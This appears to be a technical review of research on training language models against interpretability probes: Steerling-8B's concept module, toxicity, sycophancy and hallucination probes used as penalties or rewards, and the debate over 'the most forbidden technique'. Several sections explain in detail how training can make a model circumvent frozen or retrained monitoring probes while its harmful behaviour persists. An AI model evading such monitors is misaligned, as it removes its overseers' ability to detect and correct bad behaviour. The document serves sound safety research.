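Guide Labs minimised the sum of four losses with equal weights.

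| Loss | What it measures | What it is meant to prevent | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | How improbable the model finds the hidden tokens | Poor text prediction | The whole model, except where gradients are blocked |
| Concept | Disagreement between concept scores and Atlas's labels | Named scores that don't track their concepts | The network and the named detectors |
| Reconstruction | Squared distance between u and h − k* | A large residual | The unknown part only |
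| Independence | Covariance between k and u | An unknown part that repeats the known one | The unknown part only |

The concept loss has to compare a score for each token with a label for the whole chunk. It therefore combines the token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give S = 0.64. A single high score is enough to match a positive label, so the model can learn where in the chunk the concept occurs. If the label is absent, every score has to be very low, because a score of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens already gives S = 0.78.

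Atlas's labels are incomplete, but the concept loss treats unlabeled concepts as absent. If Atlas misses a passing reference to football, training lowers the football score for that passage.

The reconstruction and independence losses partly conflict. Since Atlas labels whole chunks, k* is the same for every token in a chunk. The target for the unknown part, h − k*, therefore contains all the differences between those tokens, including differences in how strongly they relate to football. The reconstruction loss trains u to include this information, while the independence loss trains it to leave out anything correlated with k. Whatever u leaves out ends up in the residual. No loss kept the residual independent of k during pretraining, but Guide Labs added a term for this in a later phase.

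### Problems during pretraining

Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about three weeks. Halfway through, scores on MMLU and WinoGrande, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, began to fall, and the MMLU score eventually dropped about a quarter from its peak. Madsen and colleagues attributed the decline to the token-hiding schedule, which raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% over the run.

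They tested this by training the final checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when they sampled the share of masked tokens uniformly from the whole range. It fell to 28.0% when they kept the share around 80%. Heavy masking is therefore a more likely cause of the decline than the concept losses.

The independence loss stayed low for most of the run and then rose sharply in the final third. By then the model was training on heavily masked text with less frequent labels from Atlas, and Madsen and colleagues think this combination made the known and unknown parts overlap. Their evidence is the timing, since they didn't vary the two factors separately. Their trials with smaller models hadn't revealed either problem, and had slightly favoured the masking schedule they later blamed.

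Guide Labs corrected the model in a further mid-training phase of 150 billion tokens. It masked tokens evenly, added mathematics and code, phased out teacher forcing, and limited each token to its 32 strongest named concepts and 128 strongest unnamed ones. MMLU accuracy rose to 46.4%.

Phasing out teacher forcing prepared the model for ordinary use, when no labels are available, but it also removed a safeguard against leakage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but didn't measure leakage.

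### What the concepts cost in performance

To find out whether concept training harms language modelling more as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained small models in four families: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes to estimate the lowest achievable loss, and then fitted

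lowest loss = a × C^α

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With the concept module, α changed from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. They describe this as a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty.

A change in α doesn't mean a fixed gap in loss, however. For diffusion models, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11% without the concept module and 15% with it. If these rates held, the models with the module would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest models, in which the module takes up most of the weights. It makes up about 89% of a model whose main network has 10 million weights, but only 4% of Steerling. The experiments therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish that the penalty is fixed.

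The paper says the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists span a factor of 17 without the module and 31 with it. Steerling used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. The better of two loss forecasts from the small models was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't show how the module affected the loss at this scale. Measuring that would require an eight-billion-weight model trained in the same way without concepts.

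Madsen and colleagues instead compared Steerling with other groups' models, which were trained with about 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), had made a similar comparison with models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. The table gives average scores in per cent. Its two columns use different tests, so their scores can't be compared.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction tuning, six tests |
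|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six, close to the gap of roughly 10% that Guide Labs reports. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, the gap grows to 26%. Part of the gap must come from differences in compute and data. LLaDA, for example, is also a diffusion model, but the lack of concept labels was not the only difference in its training.

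### Whether concepts separate better in larger models

Guide Labs defined four metrics of interpretability and ran them on its own models. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text. Concept contribution is the share of an output score that comes from the known and unknown parts together:

(|v · k| + |v · u|) / (|v · k| + |v · u| + |v · r|)

Alignment is Mistral's rating of how well the tokens each embedding favours match the concept's name. Mistral also tagged the text, named the concepts and rated the labels, so any error in how it interprets a concept could affect both the training data and the test.

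In the small models, all four metrics improved with compute. The concept and independence losses improved mainly with model size, and alignment mainly with the number of training tokens. Madsen and colleagues used these trends to forecast Steerling's results in two ways.

| Metric | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from model size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
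| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The main evidence for the claim that larger models have more disentangled representations is the independence loss, which is 1.55 for Steerling and about 5 to 20 for the small diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues add that Steerling's loss was lower than forecast, but this is true only of the forecast from compute. Its loss was two and a half times as high as the other forecast, which fitted the small models more closely, explaining 94% of the variation in this metric compared with 75% for the compute forecast.

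The independence loss also varied with the stage of training, from 1.91 after pretraining to 1.55 after mid-training and 2.86 after instruction tuning. In the small models it fell by a factor of 3 to 10 during the last fifth of training, when the researchers also limited the number of active concepts and changed how often they used the true labels.

The formula itself makes the independence loss hard to compare between models. It averages the squared covariance between every number in k and every number in u, with a factor for the number of tokens. Covariance depends on the size of the numbers as well as on how closely they are related. If the numbers in a larger model's known part were half the size but otherwise the same, its independence loss would be a quarter as high.

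The concept loss is also hard to interpret, because a detector that ignored the text might score about as well. In the test on new chunks, Atlas assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A detector that gave every concept the same probability, 0.025%, would have a loss of about 0.0023. If the language model's test data had a similar number of labels per chunk, Steerling's rounded loss of 0.002 is too close to this to show that its detectors are accurate. An AUC for each concept would be more informative.

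### How much comes from the named concepts

A concept contribution of 0.876 means that the residual supplies about an eighth of the total size of the contributions. It doesn't measure how much the named concepts supply, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the invented example, the metric is (1.6 + 5.3) / 8, or 86%, but football supplies only 20%. The metric can also understate the residual when the other parts cancel. If the concepts contribute 5 and −4 and the residual contributes 1, the metric is 90%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

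If the football embedding in the example were a hundred times shorter, (0.01, 0) instead of (1, 0), and the unknown part made up the difference, football would supply 0.016 points and the unknown part 6.884, so concept contribution would still be 86%. The concept loss wouldn't change because the detector's score is the same, and alignment wouldn't change because a shorter embedding ranks tokens in the same order. The independence loss would probably fall, since it shrinks with the size of k. A model could therefore do well on all four metrics while its named concepts had almost no effect on its predictions.

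The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a similar concern, that training the scores to match labels could make the model appear interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The named embeddings probably do have some effect. Teacher forcing encourages the model to use them, and most of them favour related words even though Guide Labs never directly trained them to do so in pretraining. However, Madsen and colleagues report only the combined share.

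The unknown part, u, may also contain information about the named concepts. The independence loss detects only linear relationships, and it compares u with the known part, k, not with the individual concept scores. Because k combines 33,732 scores into 4,096 numbers, different concepts can look alike in it. For example, suppose "tennis" and "badminton" have the same embedding and every text is about exactly one of them. Then k is the same for every text, so its covariance with u is zero, and u could distinguish the two sports perfectly without raising the loss.

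The unknown part, u, clearly contains some concepts that are not on Atlas's list. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages. Researchers could test whether u also duplicates named concepts by fitting a new probe for each named concept to u alone. Guide Labs has released the model, so outside researchers could run this test and calculate the named concepts' share of each prediction. The scaling results are harder for them to check because Guide Labs did not include the training code in its software release.

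### Steering through the concepts

If the model uses a concept's embedding to predict text, adding more of that embedding should make the text express the concept. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that steering this way should be more reliable than using a probe fitted after training, because a probe may find information that the model doesn't use.

Madsen and colleagues rescaled each embedding to a standard strength and added it to the activations of hidden tokens from a chosen layer onwards. They did this for 72 random concepts, and Mistral rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. They combined the two average ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

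| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the pretrained model made concepts more prominent than prompting did, but considerably reduced quality. Steering was also unreliable for less common concepts, about a third of which never became active in the concept module at any steering strength. This can happen because a concept's detector and its embedding have separate weights, and none of the four losses requires the detector to respond to the embedding.

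During mid-training, Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond to steering. It added concept embeddings to the activations, as in steering, and used two more losses. The first, −log s, where s is the detector's score for the added concept, trained the detector to respond to that concept. The second trained the model to give more probability to words with a high lift for the concept. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

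After this training, successful steering is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same embeddings without steering. Because steering uses a standard strength, the results also don't reflect how large each embedding normally is, so a concept that contributes almost nothing to ordinary predictions could still steer the text well. The fully mid-trained model scored 1.15, about the same as the pretrained model with a prompt, and Guide Labs reports no prompting result for the mid-trained model.

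## A toxicity probe as penalty and as judge

Guide Labs trained its concept detectors together with the model. Researchers can also fit a probe to a finished model, freeze the probe and use it to train the model further. Wehner and Fritz, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, did this in two ways. Adding the probe's score to the loss had little effect on how often the model wrote toxic replies. Using the probe to choose the better of two replies reduced toxicity by more than a third, and new probes could still detect toxicity afterwards. But this second method did not reward the model for evading the probe, so it hardly tests whether training makes probes unreliable.

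### Fitting the probes

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever writes toxic replies. They asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public online comments. A text classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

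They fit each linear probe on its own sample of 500 replies, using the activations averaged over each reply's tokens as input and the classifier's label as the target. Layer 20 gave the best validation AUC, so they used it throughout.

Probes from different samples had quite different weights, with an average cosine of 0.25 between two probes' weight vectors. If two probes with this cosine have weight vectors of equal length, moving the activations along one probe's direction changes the other's z by only a quarter as much. A held-out probe can therefore still work after the training probe has failed.

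### The gradient of the penalty

In the first experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to predict 10,000 comments. They had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn from an unfiltered scrape of social media without becoming more toxic. The loss was

total loss = text loss + λp

where the text loss measures how improbable the model finds the comments, p is the frozen probe's probability of toxicity, and λ was 1 in the main runs. Gradients passed through the probe into the model.

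The chain rule gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activations h. Since p = sigmoid(z), the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Since z = w · h + b, the gradient of z with respect to h is w. Multiplying these gives

gradient of the penalty = λp(1 − p)w

In the worked example from the first section, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and p is 82%. With λ = 1, the gradient is 0.149w, or about (0.22, 0.07). A step of size 1 against the gradient moves h to (1.78, −1.07) and lowers p to 76%.

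The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so the penalty has little effect on the texts the probe most confidently rates as toxic. The penalty max(0, 1 + z) in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* avoids this because its gradient is w for any z above −1.

In this experiment, h was an average over all N tokens in a training batch, so each token's activations received the same gradient, λp(1 − p)w/N, whether the token was an insult or a comma. The penalty therefore carries no information about which words made the text toxic, and a model can lower it by shifting every token's activations in the same direction.

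### Three ways for the score to fall

An invented example shows how the same penalty can have different results. Each text has two activations, and the frozen probe uses only the first, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Toxic texts are at (2, 0) and civil ones at (−2, 0), so the probe gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. The next word in the toxic texts is an insult, to which the model assigns the probability sigmoid(v · h), where v holds the output weights. With λ = 2, the loss on a toxic text is

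−log sigmoid(v · h) + 2 sigmoid(w · h)

Suppose v = (1, 0), so the output depends on the same number as the probe. The probability of the insult then equals p, and the loss is −log p + 2p, which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training moves the toxic texts from (2, 0) to (0, 0), and the probability of the insult falls from 88% to 50%. The concept has weakened, as the designer intended. With λ = 1, the loss would be lowest at p = 1, so the penalty would be too weak to reduce the insults at all.

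Now suppose v = (1, 1), so the output also uses the second number. At (2, 0), a step of size 1 on the text loss adds (0.12, 0.12) to h, and a step on the penalty adds (−0.21, 0). Together they add (−0.09, 0.12), so the first number falls, the second rises, and the insult stays about as probable as before. After 23 such steps, the toxic texts are near (−2, 3.9). The frozen probe gives them a 12% probability of being toxic, the same as for civil texts, which stayed at (−2, 0), but the insult still has a probability of 86%. A retrained probe that uses the second number separates the two groups perfectly.

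The score can also fall because all the texts move together. If the first number drops by 4 for every text, toxic texts end up at (−2, 0) and civil ones at (−6, 0). When v = (1, 0), the output layer can add 4 to its total to keep the model's predictions unchanged. The frozen probe no longer gives any text a probability above 50%, but its AUC is still 1.

The last two outcomes are both examples of probe evasion and of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prefer the term "circumvention", because gradient descent changes whatever lowers the loss, without any intention of hiding anything.

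Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire analysed a two-layer linear network after removing a concept's direction entirely. They proved that if the concept helps with the main task, training immediately starts to rebuild it along a direction that the output layer already uses. This matches the move towards the second number in the example. They observed the same thing in an image network that classified birds as land or water birds, using photographs whose background always matched the class. When they penalised the network's reliance on a fixed background direction, it became more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings, but its representation of the background moved away from that direction.

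### What the penalty did to Gemma

The original model's replies were toxic 22% of the time. Below are Wehner and Fritz's results after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Penalty from 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

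The model trained with the penalty gave three fewer toxic replies to the 100 test prompts. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no effect. Each condition also had only one training run. The penalty had almost no effect on the main task. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 33 on toxic comments and 34 on Wikipedia text in all three conditions.

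A search over settings also showed no clear effect. Wehner and Fritz combined ten probes by averaging their scores, picking one at random for each batch, or using them in turn. They tried each method with λ at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The final toxicity rates ranged from 32% to 42%, against 40% without a penalty in that set of runs. Using the probes in turn did best on average, but a larger λ did not consistently help.

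The gradient formula suggests a reason. When p is small, p(1 − p) is roughly e^z, so lowering z by 6.9 cancels the effect of a thousandfold increase in λ on the gradient. If a model can lower z by shifting all its activations, a much stronger penalty only produces a somewhat larger shift.

Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the probe's scores but mostly preserved their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the probe's accuracy. Their tables can't confirm this, since a uniform fall in scores leaves the AUC unchanged. The average score before and after training would show whether the scores fell.

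*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, against a frozen probe for harmfulness. The probe loss went to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's average scores for harmful and benign replies had both fallen, until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary. New linear probes worked about as well on the trained models as on the originals, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 compared with 0.88 and 0.89.

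Ordinary fine-tuning can lower a frozen probe's AUC, so a drop isn't always evasion. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that frozen probes became less accurate after fine-tuning that didn't involve them, and that retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model was learning to code, and probes refitted during training still fell to 0.792. Other updates do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four models with their later versions and found that the old probes' AUC on the main test set changed by less than 0.03, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

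The right comparison is therefore with a model fine-tuned the same way but without the penalty. By that comparison, the penalty's effect on the training probe for Gemma is 0.032 with one probe and 0.016 with ten.

### The probe as judge

In the second experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to select the replies for training. They had the original model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments and scored them with the probe. From each set of five, they paired the lowest-scoring reply, labeled "chosen", with the highest-scoring one, labeled "rejected". For comparison, they made another set of pairs using the RoBERTa text classifier as the judge.

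They then trained the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π₀(y) is the probability under the original model, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these ratios. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. Only the relative change matters, so training can also lower the loss by making both replies less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

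The original model's toxicity rate was 23% in this experiment.

| Judge of the pairs | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 10 probes, averaged | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with each of the three judges reduced toxicity, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 37. The text classifier's small lead is hard to interpret because the same classifier provided the preferences used in training and measured the final toxicity rate.

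Probes worked better on the models trained with probe-judged pairs than on the one trained with classifier-judged pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO makes a model distinguish chosen from rejected replies, and that when a probe chooses the replies, DPO rewards the model for keeping the features the probe detects.

This explanation is doubtful because of how the pairs were built. The probe scored the original model's activations before training began, and those scores were never recomputed. Whether the probe or the text classifier chose the pairs, the model was trained only on the text of the replies and on which one was preferred. Changing its activations could not turn a rejected reply into a chosen one, so neither setup rewarded evasion. If the difference in AUC is real, it must come from which replies the judges picked. In a better test, the partly trained model would write new replies,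 and the probe would score them using the model's current activations.

The difference could also be due to chance or to the smaller number of toxic replies. The paper doesn't report how many replies were used to compute each AUC. If it was the 100 test replies, the classifier-trained model had only about 11 toxic ones, and an AUC of 0.77 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Those 11 may also have been mild cases that are hard for any probe to separate from civil replies, since training had used the same classifier's verdicts. Wehner and Fritz call their results noisy and say they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or left it in place while making the replies polite.

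### An earlier probe against flattery

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe penalty slightly earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, to reduce the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Their probe used the activations of a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which replies people prefer. Reward models often favour flattering replies because people do. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted λ times the probe's score from the original reward, as Bhalla and colleagues did later, and chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward between replies to the same request.

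To test this reward, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like the poem in some requests and to dislike it in others. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the first claim led to warmer feedback. For each request, the model wrote up to 32 replies, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, feedback became more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the new one.

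The probe clearly influenced which reply was chosen, but Papadatos and Freedman never updated the language model's weights. Selecting from 32 replies can still favour one that fools the probe, but it can't teach the model to produce more such replies. Like the DPO experiment, this shows that a probe can be a useful judge, but it doesn't test whether the probe stays reliable when training pushes the model to fool it.

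### The dispute over "the most forbidden technique"

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a post called *The Most Forbidden Technique*, and its title has become a common name for training against interpretability tools. Opponents of such training want to reserve probes for testing, because a low score from a lie-detecting probe is good evidence of honesty only if nobody has trained the model to get low scores.

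In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) calls this the strongest concern but argues that researchers should study the technique anyway. Nanda, who has worked on such methods and has a team at Google DeepMind, was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire for investing in them. He doesn't claim that developers should use these methods on the most advanced models, because he doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm.

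He mainly argues that some goals are easier to specify through a model's activations than through its output, such as whether the model did something for the right reasons or behaved well only because it recognised a test. He also thinks critics apply a double standard, since all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour and he sees no fundamental reason to allow rewarding outputs but forbid using internals.

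Nanda also expects gradient descent to take the easiest route, so a probe that can be evaded may still work if changing the behaviour is easier. In the invented example, the model could evade the probe by using a second number or by shifting all the texts together. Without either route, it could have lowered the penalty only by making the insult less probable. The toxic comments made that harder, because training the model to predict them rewarded what the probe penalised. By this argument, a probe should do better when the model can learn the training data equally well with or without the unwanted behaviour.

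A commenter on Nanda's post replied that the most important thing is to have a detector that wasn't used in training. If developers train only on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations. If they train on the activations and stop detecting the bad behaviour, the model may have hidden it, and they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected AI companies to use any method that seems to work until someone proves that it makes models harder to monitor, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the method.

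Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools. Non-linear probes may still work after linear ones fail, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for others intact. He also doubted there is much of a test to protect yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. He thought it would be easy to show that a method hides information, and that critics would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks an important tool.

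Models rewarded for evading a monitor can learn to do so. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens when evasion isn't the goal, and whether other detectors still work afterwards. The high AUCs of retrained probes support Nanda on the second point, but retraining needs labelled examples. A text classifier can supply these for toxicity, but for deception, which Wehner and Fritz give as the main reason to train on probes, researchers may not know which of a model's new statements are lies. They can reuse old labelled texts, but a probe that works on those might still miss the trained model's lies.

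### Frozen and regularly retrained probes

Nanda worries more about retraining the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps. He expects that a new probe will probably work after training against a frozen one. With regular retraining, each new probe finds where the concept has moved, and the model is then trained against that probe too, so it may end up representing the concept in a way that no simple probe can detect. In the invented example, a retrained probe would start to penalise the second number. The model would then have to stop predicting insults, move the information again or store it in a non-linear form. Nanda concedes that regular retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

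Another commenter questioned this reasoning, arguing that a model that has already moved a concept from one linear direction to another will most likely make another linear move next, which a new probe would find. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on detectability by probes in general.

His guess about effectiveness fits the results of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. When the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, harmful compliance fell sharply, and the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the concept. In a separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, training against a regularly updated linear probe for dishonesty raised the model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63.

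The model can't escape the penalty by shifting all its activations uniformly, because the probe is regularly updated. At each update, the researchers refitted it to the same labelled texts using the current model's activations, so the boundary shifts with the activations and the penalty returns. The model can still lower the penalty by writing something different, though not always something a designer would want. Asked how to make a bomb, one trained model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies at the selected stages of training, and many replies, especially from one of the models, were garbled.

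His other prediction, that regular retraining would make concepts hard to probe, has little support so far from experiments on language models. After training with the updated linear probe, new linear probes for harmfulness reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90, close to the original 0.88 and 0.89. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every update, the best layer remained as easy to probe as before, though some later layers became harder.

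Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and also measured the AUC of the original probe, fitted before training. When gradients passed through the training probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether they froze the training probe or regularly refitted it. New linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86. When they used the training probe only as a reward, with no gradients passing through it, the original probe's AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

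In a longer run of 400 updates, the original probe's AUC dropped to 0.30, so it usually ranked safe replies as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes still reached at least 0.83, and non-linear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a penalty. The representation of the concept had moved, but there was little sign that it had become non-linear. Fel and colleagues ran each setting once, and Goodfire has an interest in showing that its methods are safe.

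Their clearest evidence for Nanda's concern comes from a much smaller network. They repeatedly found and removed the direction of an unwanted feature, which is like an extremely strong penalty. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could find. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost nothing, but a non-linear probe could recover the feature almost perfectly. The network was still using the feature, with an accuracy of 0.80 against a best possible 0.806.

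The language models may have avoided this because their training was gentler. In the original harmfulness experiment, training lasted only 50 steps, and a second loss term kept the models close to their original answers on ordinary requests. A longer run with a stronger penalty and a weaker second term would test more directly whether regularly retrained probes eventually cause a model to represent a concept non-linearly.

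## A hallucination probe as reward

Language models often hallucinate, meaning they write false statements that sound plausible, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Checking for hallucinations takes web searches, which are expensive to repeat for the millions of replies in a reinforcement learning run, while a probe can score each reply with little compute. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire used probe scores to reward a model for correcting its own false claims, and reported 58% fewer hallucinations. They could have achieved about half of that reduction without training the model. In a student project the same year, using a probe with a higher AUC as the reward made a model much worse at arithmetic.

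### Adapters trained together with the detector

Goodfire's project builds on *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, in which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that score every token as a model writes. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end. Their dataset, LongFact++, has more than 20,000 prompts that call for answers full of facts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in the answers. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In Wikipedia passages with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

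The simpler of their two detectors is a linear probe near the end of the network. The other adds low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, to every layer before the probe. An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has 16 columns, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The probe and the adapters train together on

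(1 − λ) × detector loss + λ × drift loss

where the drift loss limits how much the adapters change the model's text. This makes the second detector a jointly trained one, although most of the network stays fixed.

The labels used to train the detector cover more text than the error. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the label marks the whole phrase as false. Obeso and colleagues therefore start with cross-entropy on every token and gradually switch to a loss on only the phrase's highest score. If three tokens in a false phrase score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average token loss is 1.34, but the loss on the highest score is 0.11, so training stops pushing up the scores of the correct words.

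The table gives the detectors' AUCs for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The detectors were trained on answers to LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but not on the other two datasets.

| Test | 8B, linear | 8B, with adapters | 70B, linear | 70B, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
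| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the adapters raised the share of false entities caught in the larger model's answers from 65% to 72%. On MATH, however, the same measure fell from 69% to 65% for the same model, even though the AUC rose slightly.

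Unlike a linear probe, the adapters change the model's text, because the model writes with the layers they alter. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues recommend a drift loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities are from the original's and is zero if they are identical. With λ = 0.5, the 8B model had an AUC of 0.890 and a KL divergence of 0.0046, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the original's 52.8% of the time. The adapters therefore kept most of the gain in detection while changing the text little. Without a drift loss, detection was also good, but the text changed substantially.

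Obeso and colleagues report anecdotally that some of the lightly constrained models became more cautious and admitted uncertainty more often, although the loss did not reward caution. The adapters may cause this by making information about false claims more prominent just before the output layer, which can then use it.

This training rewards correct detection, so it does not push the model to evade the detector. The training also changes the model, so the higher AUC applies to the adapted model, and only the linear probe's AUC measures how well a linear detector can read hallucinations from the original one. Detectors also worked on text by other models, with AUCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on their own model's text. A frozen model can therefore help judge what a different model writes.

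### Keep, retract or correct

Obeso and colleagues tried stopping an answer as soon as a token's score got too high, but they lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, instead had the model reconsider the suspicious claim. They trained four probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-weight model from Google.

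| Probe | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim without adding a new error | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that was wrong | 0.88 |

All of these are nonlinear. The first is a small four-layer network, and the others use attention to weight some tokens more heavily than others.

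Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels. It extracted about 5 million claims from 76,849 of Gemma's answers, then checked each claim twice using web search. It rated 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, which counted as hallucinations. The remaining 12% were undecided because there was too little information or the two checks disagreed.

If the classification probe gives a claim a probability of at least 0.7, the system prompts the model separately, telling it that a grader has flagged a claim in a student's text and asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim. In one case, the model had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series twelve times, and it corrected the number to seven. In another, it had cited a paper that didn't exist. It replied that it didn't know the paper and that the reader should check the citation.

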